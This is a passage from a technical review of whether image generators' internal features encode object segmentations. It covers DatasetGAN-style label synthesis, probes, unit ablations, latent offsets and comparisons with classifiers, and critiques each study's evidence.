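Starting with weights from ImageNet classification raises the average by 33 points, and training on the synthetic dataset adds another three. The synthetic dataset adds eight points when the starting weights come from MoCo-v3, a method that learns from photographs without labels. Some of what a network learns from the synthetic masks may therefore overlap with what it learns from classification. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on the synthetic dataset from random weights, so it doesn't show how much the dataset helps on its own.

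BigDatasetGAN is also weaker evidence about a generator's features than its 1,000 classes suggest. The annotator marked only the object and its background, and BigGAN is given the class, so the label predictor has to separate the object from the background but does not have to distinguish one class from another. The predictor also receives the class as an input and uses convolutions, which let it draw on neighbouring pixels. Another trained network, an image classifier, filters out unconvincing samples.

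Li and colleagues annotated a second generator, VQGAN, without new manual work. VQGAN's encoder lets it reconstruct existing images well, so they passed the annotated BigGAN images through it and reused the masks. The VQGAN dataset gave slightly better results overall, but generating an image took about 15 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for BigGAN.

### Training images and masks together

DatasetGAN extracts labels from a trained generator without changing it. In *Semantic Segmentation with Generative Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues instead trained a StyleGAN2 to produce images and masks together. They added a small branch at each resolution that outputs a mask from the same features as the image. One discriminator compares generated images with a large unlabelled collection, and another compares generated image-mask pairs with a small labelled one. The second discriminator's gradient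 corrects masks that don't fit their images.

Li and colleagues wanted the mask to adapt to the image and not the reverse, so they kept that gradient from reaching the layers that turn features into colours. It still reaches the shared features, so the labelled examples can reshape them. Good masks from this model therefore don't show that an ordinary generator's features contain a segmentation.

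To segment a photograph x, the method inverts it and reads off the mask. An encoder E proposes a latent code, and a search then refines it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}\big(x,\, G(w)\big) + \lambda \,\big\|w - E(G(w))\big\|^2$$

where G(w) is the generated image. The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that the encoder would not recover from the image they produce, which keeps the search near codes that the generator normally receives.

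With 28,000 unlabelled portraits and 150 labelled ones, this method reached an mIoU of 76.0% on CelebA, compared with 68.5% for the best semi-supervised baseline. With 1,500 labels, the lead almost disappeared (78.1% against 77.9%). On paintings and sculptures of faces, which none of the models had been trained on, the method scored 66.3% with 1,500 labels, while a network trained on all 28,000 labels scored 64.2%.

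Li and colleagues also varied the number of unlabelled portraits. With 150 labels, the score rose from 70.5% with 3,000 portraits to 74.4% with 10,000 and 76.0% with 28,000. This suggests that much of the information needed for a mask comes from learning to generate images, although some of the gain may come from a better generator reproducing photographs more accurately.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also used their model as DatasetGAN does, generating 20,000 images and masks to train a separate network. That network scored 70.5%, five and a half points below inversion. Saha and colleagues had found the opposite for DatasetGAN on 34-part faces, where inversion was more than ten points worse. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues' encoder learned to reproduce masks as well as images, so it tends to produce codes that segment well. Their face labels were also coarser, so small reconstruction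 errors matter less. Inversion remains slow, and Li and colleagues say their method doesn't work on complex outdoor scenes because the generator can't model them.

### Starting from labelled photographs

DatasetGAN needs someone to annotate generated images, even when thousands of labelled photographs already exist. *HandsOff* (Xu, Vasileva and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by inverting a few labelled photographs and pairing the generator's features for each reconstruction with the original photograph's labels. It trains ten small classifiers on these pairs, then follows DatasetGAN for the remaining steps. Inversion errors can still misalign a label with the reconstructed image, but they affect only the 16 or 50 training photographs, not every photograph the system has to segment.

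The table compares HandsOff with an ImageNet-pretrained network whose last layer is fine-tuned on the same photographs. Scores are mIoU in per cent.

| Images | Classes | HandsOff, 16 labels | Transfer, 16 labels | HandsOff, 50 labels | Transfer, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 8 | 78.1 | 45.8 | 78.6 | 62.0 |
| Cars | 10 | 62.2 | 32.3 | 66.8 | 48.0 |
| Full-body fashion photographs | 10 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 55.7 | 55.6 |
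| Street scenes | 8 | 55.1 | 49.5 | 60.5 | 57.5 |

The advantage is around 30 points on faces and cars with 16 labels, but only about five on street scenes. Even for that smaller gain, Xu and colleagues had to train the final network a little longer on the labelled photographs themselves, because moving cars and pedestrians did not line up well after inversion.

They report 70.1% for DatasetGAN on the same face test, eight points below HandsOff. Better use of labels could explain the gap, but HandsOff also used StyleGAN2 where DatasetGAN used StyleGAN, and its training labels followed the same conventions as the test labels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, switching to labels from the test collection raised the face baselines by about two points, so label conventions probably explain only a small part of the gap.

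HandsOff also helps explain why rare classes score so poorly in few-label experiments. Xu and colleagues kept the number of training photographs fixed and increased the share that contained a rare part. The IoU rose by as much as 0.55 for car boots and 0.40 for glasses, but only by about 0.2 for hats. Many of the low scores for glasses and car boots must therefore come from a lack of examples, not from missing information in the features. This explanation fits hats less well, because Xu and Zheng's linear probe did badly on them even with its full training set. When more than about 70% of the photographs contained the rare part, scores fell because the classifiers began to find it where it didn't exist.

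### When generated images differ from real ones

Fan, Anastasio and colleagues (2022), in *Application of DatasetGAN in Medical Imaging*, obtained much worse results on chest CT scans. They trained a StyleGAN2 on 2,377 slices, annotated five organs in 30 generated slices, and trained classifiers on the features. They compared the resulting masks with hand-drawn ones for 100 new generated slices. The classifiers segmented the organs fairly well in most of these, with fewer than 1% of pixels wrong in 74 slices, but more than a quarter were wrong in 11.

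The masks were much less useful for segmenting real scans. A network trained on 500 generated slices scored an mIoU of 77.0% on generated slices but 55.1% on real slices. A network trained on 500 real slices scored 79.9% on real slices and 45.9% on generated slices. Fan and colleagues conclude that the generated slices differ systematically from the real ones.

Removing all the flawed images from the synthetic set raised the score on real slices by less than two points. Annotating 100 generated slices instead of 30 raised it by 11 points, to 66.3%. Replacing ten of the 500 generated slices with real ones raised it to 75.5%, but it is unclear how much the generated slices contributed to that score, because the study did not include a network trained on the ten real slices alone. Such a network might also do well, since organs look similar across CT scans. A poor result on photographs is therefore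 weak evidence against a generator's features, because they can describe the generated image accurately even when the image is unrealistic.

The DatasetGAN recipe is still used where real images raise privacy concerns. For the 2025 edition of a competition in segmenting the sclera, the white of the eye, the organisers supplied 11,000 synthetic training images. They made these with BiOcularGAN, a version of StyleGAN2 that generates each eye in both visible and near-infrared light (Vitek, Tomašević and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy-enhancing Sclera Segmentation Benchmarking Competition*). They trained one generator on images of 120 people and another on images of 209. For each generator, they annotated eight synthetic eyes and trained ten pixel classifiers to label the sclera, iris and pupil.

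Nine research groups trained one model on the synthetic images alone and another on a mixture that also included real photographs. The organisers ranked the models by F1 score, which for masks is the same as the Dice coefficient, combined over three test sets. The best model trained on synthetic images scored 0.798, and the best trained on the mixture scored 0.839. All nine groups did better with real photographs. Vitek and colleagues describe most of the gains as under 0.05, but six of the nine gains in combined score were larger than that, and the median of all nine was about 0.075. Some groups also changed their model or training method between the two tracks, so the gains can't all be attributed to the real photographs.

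The competition had no track for models trained only on real photographs, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by training on synthetic data instead. One of the three test sets was also synthetic, with masks from the same kind of pipeline. On the two real sets, the synthetic-data winner scored 0.824 and 0.725. These are good results given only 16 annotated eyes, but close-up photographs of eyes are among the most uniform subjects a GAN could have.

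### Diffusion models and existing masks

For more varied scenes, label synthesis has largely moved to diffusion models. *Task-Conditioned Detail Allocation for Synthetic Segmentation Data* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists DiffuMask and Dataset Diffusion, two systems from 2023 that generate images together with masks. Other systems take a hand-drawn mask of a real photograph and generate new images to fit it, for example by turning a street scene from day to night. These systems don't need to extract a mask from the generator, but the new image may no longer match the original mask.

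He and colleagues tested how much damage such images can do. They generated six variations of each street photograph in the Cityscapes dataset, automatically removed those with obvious mismatches, and trained a segmentation network on the remaining variations and the real photographs. They then tested the network on ACDC, a set of driving scenes in bad weather or at night.

| Added to the real photographs | mIoU on ACDC |
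|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.0 |
| All valid synthetic images | 42.0 |
| Up to two per photograph, chosen at random | 42.1 |
| Up to two, chosen by agreement with the mask | 42.8 |
| Up to two, chosen by He and colleagues' score | 46.3 |
| The same, plus locally repaired images | 48.9 |

Their score depends on where fine detail appears in an image. They blur the image and use a small network, trained on features from the general-purpose vision model DINOv2, to measure how the evidence for each class changes at each position. An image scores well if, for example, its detail supports "person" inside the region labelled as a person and not elsewhere. Adding synthetic data lowers performance, and choosing images this way only just makes up the loss. Most of the improvement over real photographs comes from regenerating faulty regions.

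Choosing images whose predicted segmentation agreed with the mask gained less than a point over random choice, about the same as the small gain from DatasetGAN's filter. He and colleagues' system uses masks supplied by people and checks them with DINOv2 features, so its gains are not evidence that the diffusion model's own features contain a segmentation.

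## Interventions: switching units off and shifting the latent code

A linear probe can detect information that the generator never uses. Suppose a unit is active wherever the image shows a tree, but all its weights to the next layer are zero. A probe could locate the trees perfectly from this unit's activations, yet deleting the unit wouldn't change the image.

An intervention directly tests whether the generator uses particular features. An experimenter changes those features, runs the remaining layers as usual, and compares the new image with the old one. If the trees in a scene disappear and the rest of the image stays the same, the generator was relying on those features to draw trees. However, the change can push features to values that never occur in normal operation, so the image may degrade for reasons unrelated to trees. And if the image doesn't change, other features may have supplied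 the same information.

### Matching units to objects

In GAN Dissection, Bau and colleagues first looked for units that match objects, then switched units off and on. They worked mainly with Progressive GANs trained on scenes from LSUN, a large collection of photographs. To test whether a unit matches a class such as "table", they enlarge its map to the size of the image, mark every pixel where it exceeds a threshold, and compare the marked area with a segmentation network's mask:

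$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here r_u is the map of unit u, the arrow stands for enlarging, and s_c(x) is the mask of class c in image x. The threshold t makes the unit's on/off state as informative as possible about the class, by maximising the ratio of mutual information to joint entropy between the thresholded map and the class mask, measured on a separate set of images.

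In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables that differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, with an IoU of 0.34. A unit in a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In the same layers, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of 512 matched sofas.

When Bau and colleagues compared generators, they counted a unit as matching a class if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and it classified more than 75% of pixels correctly. These thresholds are low enough that a unit marking pixels at random can pass. For example, if a class covers 15% of the pixels and a unit marks a random 10%, the expected IoU is about 0.06 and the expected accuracy is 78%.

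Human descriptions give a better idea of how many units are meaningful. Five to nine people described what each of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator highlighted. For 201 units, at least half of them used the same word, while the remaining 60% or so had no agreed description. The automatic method also labelled 154 of the 201, and most raters accepted its label for 149 of them. The human descriptions can mislead, because people saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly. They described one unit as a sofa unit, although across 1,000 images it marked mostly ceilings.

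The matches depend strongly on the layer. In the living-room generator, which has 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object. Many did in layers 4 to 7, while units from layer 10 onward matched materials, edges and colours. There are two layers at each size, so layers 4 to 7 have maps from 8×8 to 32×32. This range roughly agrees with Tritrong and colleagues' result that the 16×16 and 32×32 maps were the most useful for segmenting faces. The low resolution of these maps also helps to explain the modest IoUs, since one position in an 8×8 map covers 32×32 pixels of a 256×256 image.

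Better generators had more matching units. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN. When the discriminator was given information about how much the images in a batch vary, over 40% more types of object, part and material had a matching unit. Normalising the features at each position then increased the number of matching units by 19%. In a bedroom generator, the number of matching units and their average IoU also rose during training.

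Some of this increase may come from the segmentation network, which works better on realistic pictures. Bau and colleagues found that distortions in an older GAN's bedroom images caused the network to detect sky, ground and buildings.

### Forcing units on and off

To measure what units do, Bau and colleagues split a layer's features into a chosen set of units U and everything else. Ablation sets the chosen units to zero. Insertion sets each of them to a constant k, its average value at places where the class appears. The later layers, f, then finish the image:

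$$x_a = f(0,\ r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\ r_{\text{rest}})$$

The average causal effect of the set on class c is the difference in how much of the class the two images contain:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

The normalised effect is the share of pixels a class covers after insertion minus its share after ablation, divided by its normal share. The division makes rare and common classes comparable. Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, 30% after insertion and 5% after ablation. The difference is 0.25, and the normalised effect is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25.

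The next problem is choosing the units. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give every unit a number α between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. In the partial ablation, each unit keeps a fraction 1 − α of its value. In the partial insertion, it moves a fraction α of the way towards k. Gradient descent then minimises

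$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_2$$

where the second term discourages the search from using more units than it needs. The search starts from values proportional to each unit's IoU with the class, but after that it depends only on how the image changes. Afterwards, the 20 units with the largest α form the causal set, which is the same for every image.

### What twenty units can remove

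In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units in a layer removed most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows, but switching off the sets for tables and chairs only made those objects smaller and sparser. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On the Units of GANs*, a short version of the same study, that not every object has a simple causal encoding.

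How easily an object can be removed also depends on the scene. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes a visually similar object, such as a painting, replaced the window. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional in a scene, such as curtains in a conference room, and which are necessary, such as chairs.

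A simpler explanation is that tables may depend on many more than 20 units, the number Bau and colleagues fixed so that they could compare classes. A single layer of the dining-room generator had 31 units that matched tables or their parts. Repeating the ablation with 50 or 100 units would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another experiment by Bau and colleagues makes it less likely that ablation removes objects simply by damaging the image. They spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units that were active where images had visible flaws, then set those units to zero. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the difference between generated and real images, fell from 43.2 to 27.1. Setting 20 random units to zero left it at 43.2. Losing 20 units therefore doesn't generally make images less realistic, although the experiment didn't count objects.

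Switching units on is less reliable than switching them off, because later layers can suppress an object that doesn't suit its surroundings, such as a door in the sky.

### From units to directions

Bau and colleagues found that objects such as tables tend to depend on several units, rather than on a single detector unit that would remove them when switched off. This fits better with linear probes, in which a class corresponds to a direction in feature space and each unit contributes according to its weight. If a table direction had equal weights on 100 equally active units, switching off 20 of them would reduce the table score by only a fifth, so the tables might shrink without disappearing.

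However, the ablations don't establish that a single direction represents tables. Setting 20 units to zero removes 20 dimensions of the feature space, along with anything else those units encode.

*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) changed individual "style" numbers in StyleGAN, each of which scales one unit, and found that a single number can have a very specific effect. In a bedroom generator, 421 of these numbers affected mainly one region of the image, most often the bed (27.6%). In faces, four numbers for the ear region separately controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

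These local effects show that the generator already distinguishes the ear's location from the rest of the face. A style number scales a unit's map by the same factor everywhere, so it can change the ear alone only if the unit is active mainly around the ear or if later layers use the unit mainly there. The four controls also suggest that an ear involves several directions, so a probe's single "ear" row may summarize them.

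### Searching for an image that fits a mask

Xu and Zheng used the LSE to control what a generator draws. They leave the weights and feature maps alone and search for a latent code whose predicted mask matches a target Y:

$$\min_z\ \mathcal{L}\big(P(G(z)),\, Y\big)$$

Here P is the mask predictor, and the loss is the same cross-entropy that trains the LSE. In semantic editing, the user redraws part of an existing image's mask, and a 50-step search starts from that image's code. Additional loss terms penalise colour changes outside the edited area and codes far from the starting point.

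In one example, the user wanted to remove a person's hair. Editing by colour tended to lighten the hair instead, and a search using UNet, the separate face-segmentation network, barely changed the picture. An LSE trained on only eight labelled images followed the requested masks better, but it produced worse images when the edit involved hats or glasses, which are rare in the training data.

Conditional sampling starts from a mask alone. The method generates 10 random faces, or 100 random bedrooms or churches, picks the one closest to the target mask, and improves it over another 50 steps. Xu and Zheng generated ten images for each of 100 target masks and measured how well the images matched the masks. The table gives mIoU as a percentage for StyleGAN2. The baseline runs the same search with UNet or DeepLabV3 instead of the LSE.

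| Labelled images used to train the LSE | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2 | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| 8 | 39.4 | 21.7 | 19.6 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Baseline | 34.3 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

The LSE beats the baseline on faces and bedrooms, even though the baseline optimises against the same network that scores the images. Xu and Zheng suggest that the UNet version has trouble in the editing experiments because the gradient must pass through the whole network. The LSE avoids this problem because it computes only a weighted sum.

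The scores are still low. Xu and Zheng don't report the score of the random starting images, so it is unclear how much of the 40% on faces comes from the search and how much from all aligned portraits having similar masks.

Shifting the latent code with the LSE as a guide gives much weaker causal evidence than ablation. Changing the latent code changes the features in every layer, including those the LSE doesn't use. The final picture is one the generator could already produce, and the LSE only helps to find it. UNet can guide the same search, even though it is outside the generator and plays no part in how the generator draws a nose. Success with the LSE therefore can't show that the generator uses the directions the LSE reads.

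### One offset that paints a mask

Bhattad and colleagues also changed the latent code, but used the same change for every image. They looked for an offset d that makes a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms output a map of a scene where it would otherwise output a photograph:

$$\min_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\big\| P(G(w)) - G(w+d) \big\|_1$$

The offset d is in w+, so each layer gets its own 512 numbers. P is an existing network that estimates depth, surface orientation (normals) or object masks, and its estimates serve as the targets during the search. The search typically used about 2,000 generated scenes, though 200 were often enough, and took less than two minutes. The generator's weights never change. Adding d to the code of a new bedroom makes the generator output that bedroom's depth, normal or mask map, depending on which target was used.

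StyleGAN outputs only three colour channels, so Bhattad and colleagues searched for a separate offset for each object class. The table compares the resulting masks with those of DPT, a supervised segmentation network. Scores are mIoU against EVA-2, in per cent.

| Object | StyleGAN with offset | DPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| Pillow | 76.6 | 82.5 |
| Lamp | 71.9 | 79.3 |
| Window | 87.1 | 90.3 |
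| Painting | 84.0 | 92.9 |
| Mean | 82.0 | 87.7 |

StyleGAN comes within six points of DPT, a supervised network, but the comparison favours StyleGAN. EVA-2 supplied both the targets for the offset search and the reference masks, so the search could fit EVA-2's quirks, while DPT was not fitted to EVA-2's output. The depth comparison has the same bias. StyleGAN matched the reference network better than several supervised networks did on depth, but worse than they did on surface normals.

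The scores may also overstate accuracy on small objects. Bhattad and colleagues call each score an mIoU, which for a single object would usually mean the average of the object's IoU and the background's. If so, the lamp's own IoU would be only about 44%, because the background's would be about 99% with 99.3% of all pixels correct.

The offset still provides good evidence that the features separate objects. It is the same in every scene, so it can't encode where the lamp is in a particular bedroom. To paint lamps white and everything else black, the generator's later layers must get the lamp's position from feature maps that already contain it. In effect, those layers serve as the probe, and only the offset is trained. Because the layers are nonlinear and combine neighbouring positions, the result doesn't show that the classes are linearly separable.

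It also doesn't show how the generator produces ordinary photographs. The offset changes how every layer operates, so the generator might use the lamp's position differently when it generates a mask than when it generates an image of a room.

Bhattad and colleagues used a left-right swap as their control, and no offset could produce it. However, the swap required moving content across the image. A more demanding control would keep everything in place but ignore object boundaries, for example by asking for stripes across the bed wherever it appears. If an offset could also produce the stripes, its success with beds would be less remarkable.

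In a more informative test, Bhattad and colleagues combined the offset for normals with offsets that relight the room, using 16 lighting conditions in 214 scenes. Relighting doesn't change a room's shape, so the normals should stay the same. The normals from supervised networks changed by about eight degrees on average, while StyleGAN's changed less. This suggests that the generator encodes shape and lighting fairly separately, at least for these offsets.

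Adding the offset to the code of an inverted real photograph doesn't reliably give the right map. Bhattad and colleagues explain that current inversion methods don't preserve the way the latent space is organised. The same problem makes some accurately inverted codes hard to edit.

### Small changes to the weights

Du and colleagues obtained better maps by adding a few trainable weights to the generator. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix W:

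$$o = Wa + W_u W_l a$$

Du and colleagues added low-rank adapters to the StyleGAN2 layers that compute styles from w, and kept the original weights frozen. At rank 8, the adapter for a layer that turns 512 numbers into 512 others has 8,192 weights, compared with 262,144 in the layer's own weight matrix W. The adapters amount to 0.57% of the generator's parameters. A separate set of adapters makes the generator output normals, depth, shading or albedo (surface colour without the effects of light). The tasks did not include segmentation.

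On the same 500 images, the adapters recovered normals much more accurately than Bhattad and colleagues' offset. The offset shifts the styles by the same amount in every scene, whereas the adapters' shift depends on w and so can vary between scenes. The adapters also have about 140,000 trainable weights, roughly twenty times the number of values in the offset, so more of their accuracy could come from training.

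Du and colleagues tested whether the adapters could recover surface normals without learned features by training them on a network with random weights. The adapters failed, which shows that they need features learned in the original training. But the network came from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and there was no equivalent test on a GAN.

Of the GANs that Du and colleagues tested, StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet failed most clearly. It gave only rough normals and depth, and the albedo and shading maps failed. Du and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the generator's images. StyleGAN-XL trained on faces worked well, so the architecture is probably not the cause.

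Du and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how generators use this information to make images.

### Removing the directions a probe has found

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a linear probe on a GAN and then removes the directions the probe uses. Bau and colleagues switched off units chosen for their effect on the image, and Xu and Zheng changed the latent code, so neither study tested the LSE's class directions.

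The calculation itself is simple. In the earlier example of an LSE, the difference between the weights for hair and skin was d = (1, −2, 0, −0.5). One can remove this direction from a pixel's features x with

$$x' = x - \frac{d \cdot x}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

The example pixel changes from (2, 0.5, −1, 1) to roughly (1.90, 0.69, −1, 1.05). Its hair and skin scores are now both 2.43, so the LSE's scores no longer determine which of the two it is.

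If removing that direction turned the hair in the image into skin, or something between the two, the generator must have been using it. If the hair stayed the same, the probe would have been detecting information that wasn't necessary for generating the hair, or that the generator also stored elsewhere. Removing random directions would show whether any disturbance of the same size has a similar effect.

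The LSE uses features from all the layers together. Changing an early layer also changes the later ones, and those later layers might restore the removed information. An experimenter would therefore need to edit each layer in turn as the generator runs, using that layer's part of the direction.

*PandA* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2022) came close to this test without using a probe. It broke a layer's feature maps down, without labels, into directions that describe appearance and maps that describe where each appearance occurs. In all five generators it studied (Progressive GAN, BigGAN and three versions of StyleGAN), one direction corresponded to "background".

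Oldfield and colleagues mapped the background by taking the dot product of this direction with the features at each position. When they added a multiple of the direction to the features at an object's position, the object disappeared and the generator filled the gap with a suitable background. The generator's later layers therefore respond to the same direction that can be used to segment the image.

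They showed these removals only in example pictures, so it is unclear how often the removals work. Adding a large amount of "background" to an object's features may also overwrite the object without showing how the generator normally separates it from its surroundings. Oldfield and colleagues report that editing feature maps tends to cause more visible flaws than editing latent codes, and that removing a tree can leave its shadow behind.

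*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) changes the generator's weights instead of its features. It treats a layer as a memory that turns one vector, the key, into another, the value. As *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) explains, a small change to the weights can give the key for "dome" the value for "tree", so that trees replace domes throughout the generated images. In the simplest linear case, with key k and new value v, the change is

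$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

The new weights map k to v and leave the output for any vector perpendicular to k unchanged. The method needs further steps to handle nonlinear layers and protect other objects. Its success suggests that a direction for domes affects what the generator generates. But the direction comes from examples that a user selects, and may differ from the one a segmentation probe would find.

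Chen and colleagues did use a probe's directions to edit images, but in Stable Diffusion, which is not a GAN. A linear probe separated the main object from its background, and they shifted the object's predicted mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Then they adjusted the network's features until the probe predicted the new mask, without changing the text prompt or the starting noise. They edited only the first five of the 15 steps that produce an image, because later edits couldn't move the object effectively.

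In 1,855 trials, the object in the new image overlapped the target mask with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object. The object therefore tended to move to where the edited features placed it, which is direct evidence that the diffusion model uses information along the probe's directions.

The edits didn't exactly follow the probe's class directions. For a linear probe, the gradient at each position is a weighted sum of those directions, but Chen and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately. Random edits of the same size would have been a stronger baseline than the unedited image. Both points would be easy to address in a GAN, which generates the whole image in a single pass and where an experimenter could subtract the class direction itself.

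## Comparisons: generator features beside those of classifiers and other networks

Scene classifiers also learn from photographs without segmentation masks. If their features separate objects as well as a generator's do, the separation may come from learning about photographs in general and have little to do with learning to generate them.

### What each task requires

A classifier only has to preserve what affects its answer. If two photographs of a bedroom differ only in where the bed is, a scene classifier should label both "bedroom", and its last layers could compute identical features for them. A generator must compute different features to produce the two images, because its later layers would turn identical features into identical images.

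A generator's features are therefore more complete than a classifier's, but not necessarily easier to read. Objects might even be easier to separate in a classifier's features, because the classifier discards the lighting. A generator's features also cover only what it draws, so a church generator that leaves out people has no features for them.

Because classifiers and generators do different tasks, units that match whole objects should be most common at different depths in the two networks. A classifier turns pixels into a concept, so its object units should be most common near the output. A generator turns a vector that describes the whole image into pixels. Its first feature maps are too coarse to outline most objects and its last ones deal with colour and texture, so object units should be most common somewhere in between.

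### One method for a classifier and a GAN

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the same test to a classifier and a generator in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. The classifier was VGG-16, trained on 1.8 million photographs to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and the generator was a Progressive GAN trained on images of kitchens. For each unit, they marked the positions where its activation was in the top 1% of its values, then computed the IoU between the marked area and a segmentation network's mask for each of 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours. They counted a unit as matching a concept if the IoU exceeded 4%.

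That threshold is stricter than it sounds. A unit that marked a random 1% of the pixels would have an expected IoU below 1%. If a class covers a share c of the pixels, and c is at least 1%, the best possible score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{0.01}{c}$$

which a unit reaches when all its marked pixels lie inside the class. A class that covers more than a quarter of the pixels can therefore never count as a match, however well a unit tracks it.

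| | Scene classifier | Kitchen generator |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where object matches peak | Last of 13 convolutional layers | Fifth of 15 |
| Size of the map there | 14×14 | 16×16 |
| Object matches | 51 | 19 |
| Part matches | 22 | 41 |
| Material matches | 12 | 1 |
| Colour matches | 8 | 6 |

Both predictions about layers hold, and the generator's peak also falls within the range that GAN Dissection found for living rooms. However, the two peaks are at the same scale. VGG-16's peak layer has 14×14 positions for a 224×224-pixel input, and the generator's has 16×16 for a 256×256-pixel output, so each position covers 16×16 pixels in both. VGG-16 has no coarser convolutional maps, because the three layers that follow are fully connected. The difference between a peak in the last convolutional layer and one in the middle of the generator therefore partly reflects where each design puts maps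 at this scale.

The counts are harder to compare. Bau and colleagues count distinct matched classes for the classifier but matching units for the GAN, and several units can match the same class. A network trained on 365 kinds of scene also has far more objects to learn than one trained on kitchens. The "parts" include the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects as well as named parts such as a chair's leg. The segmentation network that supplied the masks has an mIoU of only 23.4% on objects in ordinary photographs, and may do worse on generated images.

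The study shows that object units can form in a classifier that has no object labels and never learns to generate images. None of the 365 scene labels is "airplane", but one unit in VGG-16 distinguishes airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. In the GAN, a window unit predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated kitchen will have a large window. The generator also draws many large windows without activating this unit, so other units must be able to produce them.

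### Removing units from both networks

The classifier's airplane unit responds to an airplane already in the image, whereas the generator's lamp unit is active before the lamp appears and may help produce it. Removing units therefore tests how they contribute to recognition in the classifier and to drawing in the generator.

The classifier depends on a few units for each scene. Bau and colleagues measured how well it distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer lowered the accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Those four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was 77.7%.

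In a GAN trained on churches, removing the 20 units that best matched trees, as measured by IoU, reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%. Differences between the two experiments could make this dependence look weaker than the classifier's. The classifier's 20 units were chosen because removing them most impaired its recognition of the class. The measures also differ, because a small change in the evidence for a scene can flip a classifier's answer, while tree pixels can disappear gradually.

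Where trees disappeared, the GAN generated the walls and windows they had hidden. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed more of the building than the original image showed. If so, its features would contain information that no segmentation of the visible image could reveal. But the later layers could also have generated the wall only after the tree was gone, using the building on either side. To distinguish these explanations, one could test whether a probe can predict the hidden windows from the features before the tree is removed.

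### Units that different networks share

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues used no masks or class names to look for units that behave alike in different networks. They compared three GANs (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN) with five networks that take images as input. These were a ResNet50 classifier trained with ImageNet labels, a CLIP model trained on captioned images, and three networks trained on images alone (two versions of DINO and a masked autoencoder, MAE).

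The procedure begins with 1,600 images from a GAN, which the other networks then take as input. This gives every network features for exactly the same images, with no need for inversion. The feature maps are enlarged to a common size, and each GAN unit g is compared with each unit d of another network by their correlation over all images i and positions p:

$$\rho(g,d) = \frac{\sum_{i,p}(g_{ip}-\bar g)(d_{ip}-\bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,p}(g_{ip}-\bar g)^2\;\sum_{i,p}(d_{ip}-\bar d)^2}}$$

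The bars denote averages. If a GAN unit has the values 0, 1, 0 and 3 at four positions, and a classifier unit has 10, 20, 10 and 40, their correlation is 1, because correlation depends on the pattern of the values and not on their scale.

Two units form a pair if each is among the other's five best matches. A GAN unit counts as shared only if it has a partner in every network. The last step groups GAN units that behave alike, so that five units for "face" count as one concept. About 50 concepts typically remained, from generators with thousands of units. For ImageNet's class of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt. They also included contours, shading and skin tone, which don't correspond to objects or parts.

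The shared concepts make it less likely that a GAN's part units are specific to generating images. They don't show how much of the full segmentation the networks share, because most units have no match and a class may be spread over many units. The matching rule requires only that two units be among each other's best matches, so a pair can qualify with a low correlation. The study reports no comparison with untrained networks. Correlation can also reflect context. In one generated image of a dog with its mouth closed, a "tongue" unit was active in both StyleGAN-XL and DINO where the tongue would normally be.

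The method failed on diffusion models, possibly because each step already receives a noisy version of the image and has less need to create objects from scratch. A follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), found shared units in diffusion models that produce an image in one step. It matched these models with CLIP-type networks, DINOv2 and Pixio, using 50,000 generated images. Untrained networks gave few matches. Shuffling the positions so that the two networks' activations no longer lined up left only about 20 to 100 matches.

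The number of shared units grew with the number of units x roughly as

$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 < \alpha < 0.7$$

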